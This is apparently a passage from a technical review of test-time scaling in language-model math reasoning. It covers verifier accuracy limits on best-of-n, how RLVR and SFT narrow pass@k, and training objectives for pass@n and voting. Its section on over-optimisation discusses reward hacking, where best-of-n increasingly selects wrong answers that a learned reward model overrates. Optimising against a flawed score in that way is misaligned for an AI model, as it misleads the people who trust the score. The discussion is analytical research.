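The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, which gave best-of-n a limit of 0.931 for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose the problems are harder, so that the model is right only 10 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The limit becomes

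$$\frac{0.1\times 0.7}{0.1\times 0.7 + 0.9\times 0.3} = \frac{0.07}{0.34} = 0.206$$

Both changes contribute to the fall:

| Chance that one answer is right | Verifier with $t=0.9$, $f=0.1$ | Verifier with $t=0.7$, $f=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.778 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.206 |

In the worst case, best-of-n still doubles the accuracy of a single answer, but the gain has shrunk from 33 points to 11. Best-of-n does worse than a single answer if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. If it accepts 30% of right answers ($t = 0.3$) and 50% of wrong ones ($f = 0.5$), accuracy approaches 0.06 as $n$ grows, compared with 0.1 for a single answer.

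Reward models get less accurate on unfamiliar material. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 65.7 per cent after the researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. It also reports that models trained on GSM8K or MATH to score individual steps do well on fairly simple problems but worse on AIME-level ones.

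Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the effect of difficulty by training DeepSeekMath 7B and its verifiers on MATH problems from all but one difficulty level, then evaluating them on the level left out. During a verifier-guided search, the model wrote several possible continuations at each step, and the verifier chose which to keep. The researchers measured how often at least one finished solution was right, and compared this with the rate for plain sampling of the same number of solutions.

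With 32 solutions, the search did worse than plain sampling because the verifier often discarded every promising partial solution. The table shows the gap in per cent. An outcome verifier estimates whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a process verifier judges each step.

| Verifier | Level 4, in training | Level 4, left out | Level 5, in training | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
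| Outcome | 19.3 | 25.8 | 23.9 | 32.8 |
| Process | 43.8 | 46.1 | 37.8 | 39.1 |

The gap was wider on the unfamiliar level in all four comparisons, though only slightly for the process verifier, which already performed poorly on familiar levels. The size of these losses doesn't apply to best-of-n, where the verifier only ranks finished solutions and can't prevent the model from writing a good one.

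Other verifiers have transferred well. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge steps, using solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The verifier then guided searches by 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two problem sets absent from its training data. On 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, the search scored 60.0 per cent, against 30.0 for voting with about the same number of tokens. On 301 ASDiv problems, it scored 98.0 against 95.0.

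The AMC gain is 12 problems out of 40, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the new problems were fairly similar to the familiar ones, since MATH already contains AMC problems from earlier years, and ASDiv resembles GSM8K but is easier. The verifier was also four times the size of the model it guided, so a user would pay much more per token than the comparison suggests.

### Too many samples for an imperfect verifier

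As $n$ grows, best-of-n depends on an ever smaller group of answers at the top of the verifier's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write its accuracy as

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where $u$ is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $Q(u)$ is the chance that an answer in that position is right. At $n = 64$, about half the answers that best-of-n returns come from the top 1 per cent.

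A verifier can therefore be good overall and still fail. Suppose that 50 per cent of the answers in the bottom half of the ranking are right, and 90 per cent of those above them, except in the top 1 per cent, where only 20 per cent are right because the verifier overrates some kind of wrong answer. The formula gives:

| Answers sampled | 1 | 5 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-n | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

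When the verifier chooses among sampled answers, five give much better results than one, but 64 give worse results than one. The verifier's fault affects so few answers that it would barely show up in a test of how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one.

Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere along the ranking. To study what causes such a fall, they model the score as the answer's true value plus a random error. If the errors are Gaussian, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score is strong evidence of a right answer, and accuracy keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are more common, so an extreme score is more likely to come from an error, and accuracy eventually returns to that of a single answer.

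Accuracy can fall further if scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones, because the bad ones then get most of the highest scores. This could matter on unfamiliar problems, since the 2025 survey reports that reward models' scores vary much more on unfamiliar data.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward the "hacking threshold". *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also attributes the decline to larger batches making it more likely that the winner is an answer that the learned score misjudges.

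Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed the decline on mathematics. They drew up to 512 answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and chose among them with OASST, a reward model trained on general assistant conversations. They also tried penalising unusual answers. For this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary GSM8K answers, then subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Accuracy is in per cent.

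| Test | Reward model, best $n$ | Reward model, $n=512$ | With penalty, best $n$ | With penalty, $n=512$ | Penalty alone, $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, the penalty did better at $n = 512$ without the reward model than with it. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The mistake in that solution was to calculate Raymond's laundry as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's.

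The MATH-500 figures look too low. Mittal and colleagues measured 38.2 per cent for a single answer from a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. The marking program may have missed many correct answers, and the GSM8K example also did not use the required answer format. Some of the decline may therefore come from a preference for long answers that the program can't parse.

Gui and colleagues found more favourable results. They drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none produced a statistically supported decline in accuracy at any $n$ up to 256. On MATH-500, accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was highest at 256 answers. With Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy peaked at 64 answers and then fell by half a point, which could be chance.

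They also tested 13 reward models on five public sets of answers, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers ranked in the top eighth were less accurate than the average answer. All six were on a programming test, and none was on MATH.

The two studies differ in the answering model, the reward models and the largest $n$, so they don't contradict each other. Yu, Wu and Block also saw a decline on GSM8K with two smaller Skywork models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Over-optimisation is a risk with a small or general-purpose reward model, but it may not appear with a good one at the values of $n$ that most users can afford.

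An exact checker doesn't have this weakness on familiar or unfamiliar problems. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to compare fine-tuning, voting and best-of-n on the same model and the same out-of-distribution word problems. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on AddSub, ASDiv and SVAMP. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* compared voting with a verifier on ASDiv but included no fine-tuned answering model. Both studies used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but in differently trained versions, so their scores are not comparable.

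## Why can fine-tuning narrow what a model can solve?

Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) and still reduce the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts (pass@n for large *n*). Researchers often call the set of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts its "reasoning boundary". Most of the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and more of it concerns RLVR and SFT than DPO.

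Narrowing requires at least two problems, with the model getting better at one and worse at another. On a single problem, if training raises the chance $p$ of a right answer, then for every $n$ it also raises $1-(1-p)^n$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples is right.

### Two problems and a crossover

Suppose one problem can be solved with ordinary algebra and another only by checking cases one by one. The base model sometimes tries each approach, and it solves the algebra problem with probability 0.30 and the casework problem with probability 0.05. Most training problems can be solved with algebra, so training makes the model use algebra almost every time. The tuned model solves the algebra problem with probability 0.90 and the casework problem with probability 0.001. The table gives the average pass@n over the two problems.

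| Answers drawn | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.502 |
| 32 | 0.903 | 0.516 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 0.560 |

The tuned model is far better with one answer, and the base model overtakes it at the fifth.

These figures assume that someone recognises a right answer whenever it appears. A vote over many answers from the base model would rarely solve the casework problem, because the right answer would win only if no wrong answer came up more than 5 per cent of the time. Such a vote would therefore usually solve at most the algebra problem, whichever model wrote the answers.

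The base model overtakes the tuned model in best-of-n only when the verifier is good. With 128 answers and the verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the base model averages 0.558 and the tuned model 0.498. That is a lead of 6 points, compared with 44 with an exact checker. With the average acceptance rates that Iyengar measured for language-model judges (93.1 per cent of right answers and 50.7 per cent of wrong ones), the base model falls behind, averaging 0.264 to the tuned model's 0.472.

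### The crossover in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this crossover by comparing base models with their RLVR-trained versions. For their main mathematical comparison, they used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They drew 128 answers per problem on the easier tests and 1,024 on the harder ones, and gave each base model and its trained version the same prompt.

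The trained models were ahead when *k*, the number of answers, was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of answers. On Minerva at *k* = 128, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved roughly 24 more of the 272 problems than its trained version, a lead of about 9 percentage points. Two other models, trained specifically for competition problems, started with a lead of up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 and also lost it as *k* grew. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave the same pattern.

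Lucky guesses alone could produce a crossover, because a model with more varied answers guesses more numbers. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with an accuracy below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, at least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without working. The base model then had sound reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. The check is convincing for GSM8K but gives weaker evidence for AIME, where lucky guesses are a greater concern.

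Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's did not recover the rest. Training had also changed how the model chose an approach, as in the algebra example, and a user can't undo that with the temperature setting.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that RLVR teaches no new reasoning at all. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports their argument. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved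 all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5 per cent of its samples on them were right. Wu and colleagues had found similar evidence in their check on Mistral.

RLVR does more than concentrate probability on answers the model already favours, since Mittal and colleagues got far worse results when they rewarded likelihood instead of correctness. Some fine-tuning also doesn't narrow what a model can solve. When Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a much stronger model's solutions, it scored well above its base model at every *k*.

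### Training on problems the model already solves

The narrowing increases with training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it during training. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
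| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model's pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems rose by 3.2 points, while its pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. On MATH-500, however, the model at step 150 was ahead of the base model by about 40 points on pass@1 and by 1 point on pass@256, so the base model's advantage at large *k* appeared only later in training.

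Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the pattern to training updates on problems the model can already solve. GRPO typically draws eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is right, the best estimate of $p$ is 1/8, and then pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the favoured solutions more dominant. Only problems with no right answer among the eight leave room for improvement.

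Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent, so most of the later computation went to problems on which it had little room to improve. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and Olympiad Bench, the chance that a single answer is correct, rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent. Over the same period, pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

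The table gives their pass@k results, in per cent, for the base model before and after 20 epochs of GRPO, and shows where the crossover falls on tests of different difficulty.

| *k* | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
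| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The base model is ahead of the fine-tuned model by the eighth sampled answer on MATH-500 and by about the sixteenth on AIME, where the final gap is two problems out of 30.

To test the explanation, Chen, Zheng and colleagues ran separate training runs, each updating the model only on problems it had solved a certain number of times. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests, and the more successes the problems had, the lower pass@256 was. Ordinary GRPO doesn't update the model when all eight attempts in a group fail, but these runs scored each wrong answer as −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group. The model therefore learned to avoid the wrong answers it had just given, which made other answers more likely.

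They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved as training went on. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. A model with a 0.3 per cent chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 46 per cent of the time, so it can seem to gain or lose the ability to solve it without changing. The experiments with restricted updates are better evidence, because they changed the cause and the average moved as predicted.

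If this explanation is right, stopping early should avoid much of the damage. The base model's pass@256 on Minerva was 80.9 per cent. After training with a GRPO-like method that puts less weight on right answers, it was 79.4 per cent at five epochs and 77.9 at 20. Pass@1 was 2.9 points lower at five epochs than at 20, but still 11.6 points above the base model's.

### Overconfidence

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training solution. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, 2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with this loss on 12,000 MATH problems, then tested it on the other 500. The model gave its answers directly, with no working.

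| Epochs of training | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) | pass@4K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Pass@1 rose with every epoch and pass@256 fell with every one, ending about 21 points lower.

They trace the fall to overconfidence. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding the model for putting more probability on the training answer, even when that answer is already likely. On test problems too, the model puts more and more probability on its most likely answer. By the end of training, only a small fraction of these very confident answers were right, so extra samples mostly repeat the same mistake. Easy problems contribute most. Late in the first epoch, new training examples from MATH's easiest level were already lowering pass@256, although they had helped at the start.

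Their remedy is a loss that asks only for the right answer to turn up at least once in $N$ draws:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log\!\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the right answer $y$. With $N = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $N$, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N(1-p)^{N-1}\,p}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

This factor is close to 1 when $p$ is tiny and drops towards zero once $p$ is well above $1/N$. With $N = 128$ and the probabilities from the two-problem example, an answer at 0.001 gets 94 per cent of the usual push, one at 0.05 gets about 1 per cent, and one at 0.30 gets practically none. Training therefore does almost nothing to raise the probability of an answer that 128 draws would almost certainly find.

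The loss limited the model's confidence, and models trained with it beat the cross-entropy model at large *k* but did worse with a single answer. The best setting of $N$ in training was always close to the number of answers sampled in the test, so to choose $N$, a developer has to know in advance how many answers the user will sample.

The damage was much milder when the model learned to write out its working, as reasoning models do. With ordinary cross-entropy, pass@64 was 51.2 per cent after one epoch, 61.7 after three and 60.9 after five, and the drop between three and five epochs is within the margin of error. After five epochs, the model trained with the new loss scored 64.3 per cent on pass@64 and 7.8 on pass@1, against 60.9 and 9.9 with cross-entropy. The 21-point fall in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how SFT affects a model that reasons at length.

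Formal theorem proving is a natural use for such a model because a proof-checking program can verify each step exactly. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model to write proofs, applying their loss to each step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem on MiniF2F, a set of formally stated competition problems, the success rate was 37.4 per cent with cross-entropy and 39.5 per cent with the best setting of the new loss. Several narrow models that differ from one another can together prove more theorems than one model given the same total number of attempts. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different settings, one of them with plain cross-entropy, gave 43.6 per cent, while the cross-entropy model reached 39.5 per cent with as many attempts as the five combined.

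### Shared weights

A network uses the same weights for every problem, so any change in its results on the test problems, good or bad, is a side effect of training on other problems. The formula for ideal preference optimisation leaves out these side effects, so it never predicts that those results will get worse.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how bad the side effects of fine-tuning will be. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in dozens of SFT and GRPO runs on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. GRPO left those scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The drop was sharpest after SFT on mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss elsewhere.

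The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one, and the average is over problems from the new task. This quantity is large when the fine-tuned model gives very low probability to answers that the starting model often gave. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a curve fitted to this quantity explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. In the language models, such a curve explained 71 per cent. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

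Shenfeld and colleagues then tested why GRPO changes the model less. GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones, so they tested these two features separately. Models trained only on their own right answers, sampled afresh during training, forgot as little as models trained with GRPO. Models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO, also learned from wrong answers, but they used fixed text from elsewhere and forgot about as much as models trained with SFT. In these tests, the amount of forgetting depended on the source of the training text, not on the use of wrong answers.

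DPO on pairs the model wrote itself should fall in between, though they didn't test it. Kim and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, since the short, aided solutions that did so much damage were very unlike what the model wrote without help.

However, a method that causes little forgetting can still narrow what a model can solve. RLVR causes the least forgetting by this measure, yet it has the best-documented narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. Staying close to the starting model protects unrelated skills better than it protects rare solutions to mathematical problems.

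Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a model presents its answers on others, because the tasks share weights. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short reinforcement learning runs mostly taught the expected answer format. Response length can carry over in the same way, which is how Saha explains the GSM8K loss. The model may still be able to solve the problem but reach its output limit before it gives the answer.

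### When training widens the range

Several research groups report that training extended what a model could solve. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups differed in how long they trained, which models they started from, how many answers they sampled and how they graded them.

Training length accounts for some of the disagreement. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than the others here. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found early gains, but followed by a decline instead of a plateau. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the opposite order, in which early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning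 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) for the similar conclusion that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend this range.

How often the model sees the same problems may matter more than the number of training steps. Yue and colleagues' 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through 2,000 problems, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues made 20 passes through about 7,500. A long run on a large and varied set of problems could give quite different results. Even so, the gains from reinforcement learning look modest on a strict test. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail in 1,024 attempts. Three models trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it had failed, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

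The training objective can also affect which problems a model can solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a different objective with GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the new objective solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or the GRPO model solved, and three more.

How much a model can gain or lose from fine-tuning depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K went up. A partly trained model has more to learn, and 32 answers may also be too few to reveal a loss in what the model can solve.

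The size of *k* probably explains the best-known result in favour of DPO. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Li and Lu (2024) first trained Flan-T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then ran DPO on pairs of the model's own right and wrong answers. DPO barely changed pass@1 but clearly raised pass@10, and the model also produced a larger number of distinct correct solutions to the training problems. They conclude that DPO makes solutions better and more varied.

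This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose trained models were also ahead at *k* = 10. Wang, Li and Lu also used different decoding for the two scores they compared, greedy for pass@1 and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 for pass@10. If DPO made the sampled answers more accurate without changing many greedy ones, pass@10 would rise with no increase in variety. Wu and colleagues measured variety directly over several rounds of training and found that it fell.

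#### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues report the largest extension, and they designed their training to produce it. Their method gives GRPO something to learn from on problems where every attempt fails, by repeating three steps:

1. The model answers each training problem up to 256 times, with three different random seeds. The position of the first right answer shows how hard the problem is for this model.
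2. A teacher model writes solutions to a few problems near the edge of what the model can do, or just beyond it, and the model trains on them with SFT. Each round used between 20 and 43 of these solutions.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen for its current level.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base model's, over five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500). Ordinary RLVR ended 0.5 points below the base models on average, with results ranging from a loss of 18.2 points for Llama 3.1 on MATH-500 to a gain of 24.4 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed. They also failed 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

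The teacher's solutions give the model information it didn't have, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model extends that range. The curriculum also takes a lot of computation, since with about 1,950 training problems, the first step can require generating up to 1.5 million answers each time.

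#### How marking affects the comparison

Grading mostly affects scores when *k*, the number of sampled answers, is small. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text. With one answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5 per cent on MATH-500 in their tests and 17.7 per cent in Cai and colleagues'. With 256 answers, the scores were 96.2 and 94.1 per cent, because a model that sometimes gets the format right will do so at least once in 256 tries. Part of RLVR's lead at *k* = 1 therefore comes from better formatting, and the base model makes up that part when *k* is large.

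Chen, Zheng and colleagues reduced this effect by accepting a solution if any boxed expression in it matched the known answer, which raised the base model's scores on every test. They also point out that strict marking can lower the scores of models trained with methods that preserve variety, because those methods do less to make a model present its answers in one consistent way.

A token limit can make a model seem able to solve fewer problems than it can. Cai and colleagues started one of their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025. It scored 15.2 per cent on MATH-500 with one answer per problem and 78.2 per cent with 256. Kim and colleagues measured an older, smaller DeepSeek model at 92.2 per cent with one answer. The most likely explanation is that a token limit cut off most of the newer model's long solutions, though Cai and colleagues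 don't state their limit. If so, the model could already solve some of the problems that the curriculum seemed to bring within reach, and it had learned to finish them sooner.

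## Can a model be fine-tuned so that sampling it works better?

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a single answer more accurate, but a developer who expects users to sample many answers can train the model for that instead. On MATH, models trained this way gain roughly 4 to 8 percentage points of pass@n at large *n*, and most lose about 2 points of single-answer accuracy.

### Why one answer is the wrong target

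In the example of the algebra problem and the casework problem, training helps a user who draws one answer. With 32 answers, the base model already solves the algebra problem more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so training adds almost nothing there. On the casework problem, training lowers the chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 from 81 to 3 per cent.

The slope of pass@n shows how much a small improvement on each problem is worth:

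$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^n\Big] = n(1-p)^{n-1}$$

Training for pass@n multiplies the ordinary update on a problem by this factor:

| Chance that one answer is right | *n* = 1 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 23 |
| 5% | 1 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.66 | 0.0005 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.013 | under 0.000001 |

Training for pass@n gives almost no weight to problems that the model solves reliably and more weight to hard ones. The hardest problems still don't dominate training, because the ordinary update is small when right answers are rare. If training adjusts the log-odds of a right answer, which has probability $p$, the ordinary update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The pass@n update is proportional to $np(1-p)^n$, which is largest at $p = 1/(n+1)$, or 11 per cent for eight answers and 3 per cent for 32. The confidence-limiting loss of Chen,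 Raventós and colleagues applies the same idea to supervised fine-tuning.

### Training for best-of-n and pass@n

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first methods for training a language model specifically for best-of-n. In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes *N* answers, a verifier picks one, and the reward depends on whether that answer is right. When it is, training makes that answer more likely and makes any answer the verifier would have ranked above it less likely. The model therefore learns to avoid answers that fool this particular verifier.

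With an exact checker, best-of-n accuracy equals pass@n, which simplifies the method. Chow and colleagues derive separate weights for right and wrong answers, which together give exactly the factor $n(1-p)^{n-1}$.

Training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on MATH with a learned verifier raised its best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent and its single-answer accuracy from about 22 to 26 per cent. Training for pass@n raised pass@32 from 60.0 to 67.0 per cent, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. Each method mainly improved the measure it was trained for. The model trained with the verifier gained little pass@32, and the methods that used the true answers in training gained much less best-of-32 accuracy. A developer therefore needs to know both how many answers the user will sample and how the user will choose among them.

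The best temperature also depends on the selector. With an exact checker, the best temperature rose with *n*. With the learned verifier, lower temperatures generally worked better, and at high temperatures accuracy fell as *n* grew, because the extra randomness produced more wrong answers that the verifier could mistake for correct ones.

Chow and colleagues tested transfer on two other mathematical benchmarks, Functional MATH and MathOdyssey, and pass@n improved clearly on both. They did not test school word problems.

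### Giving credit within a batch

*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pass@k and majority voting as training objectives. For pass@k, its method rewards each answer by how much it changes the batch's score. A right answer gets a reward of 1 if every other answer is wrong and 0 if another is also right. Three of the five sampled answers to the Natalia's clips problem reach the correct total of 72, so every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the batch.

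Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, get more information from each batch by drawing more answers than the target *k* and averaging over every subset of size *k*. If *c* of *n* answers are right, each right answer earns $k/n$ and each wrong one earns

$$\frac{k}{n}\left[1 - \binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right]$$

A wrong answer can be rewarded because another answer in its subset may be right. For Natalia's clips with $k = 2$, the reward is 0.4 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the problem were harder and only one of the five answers were right, the rewards would be 0.4 and 0.1, so the model would learn more. If four were right, every answer would get 0.4 and training would no longer favour the right ones.

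The table gives pass@n on MATH, in per cent, for two models that Walder and Karkhanis trained with different targets.

| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

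Training for pass@8 already gives better results when four answers are sampled, but it lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points when only one is. Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing *k* during training can improve both measures. These results come from MATH itself, so they don't measure transfer to word problems.

### Training for a vote

Pass@n training assumes that someone will recognise a right answer, which a vote can't do. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the method to other ways of choosing. They work out how the chance of a right final result depends on $p$, then multiply the ordinary update by the slope. For a vote over *N* answers in which the right answer needs *k* votes to win, the factor is

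$$N\binom{N-1}{k-1}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

With five answers and three votes needed, this is $30p^2(1-p)^2$. It is 1.9 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.24 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so training concentrates on problems where the vote is close. The formula treats the number of votes needed, *k*, as fixed, but that number depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

For best-of-n, the factor is $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the chance that another answer scores lower. This is also the probability density of the winning answer's position in the verifier's ranking, so only answers near the top have much influence. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this version on protein design, not mathematics.

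Their mathematical tests used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained and tested on MATH. All figures are percentage accuracy under the stated way of sampling.

| Training | Tested with | Ordinary training | Training matched to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | pass@64 | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| SFT, answers only | pass@1 | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| SFT, written solutions | vote of 16 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
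| Reinforcement learning | pass@32 | 35.8 | 40.0 |
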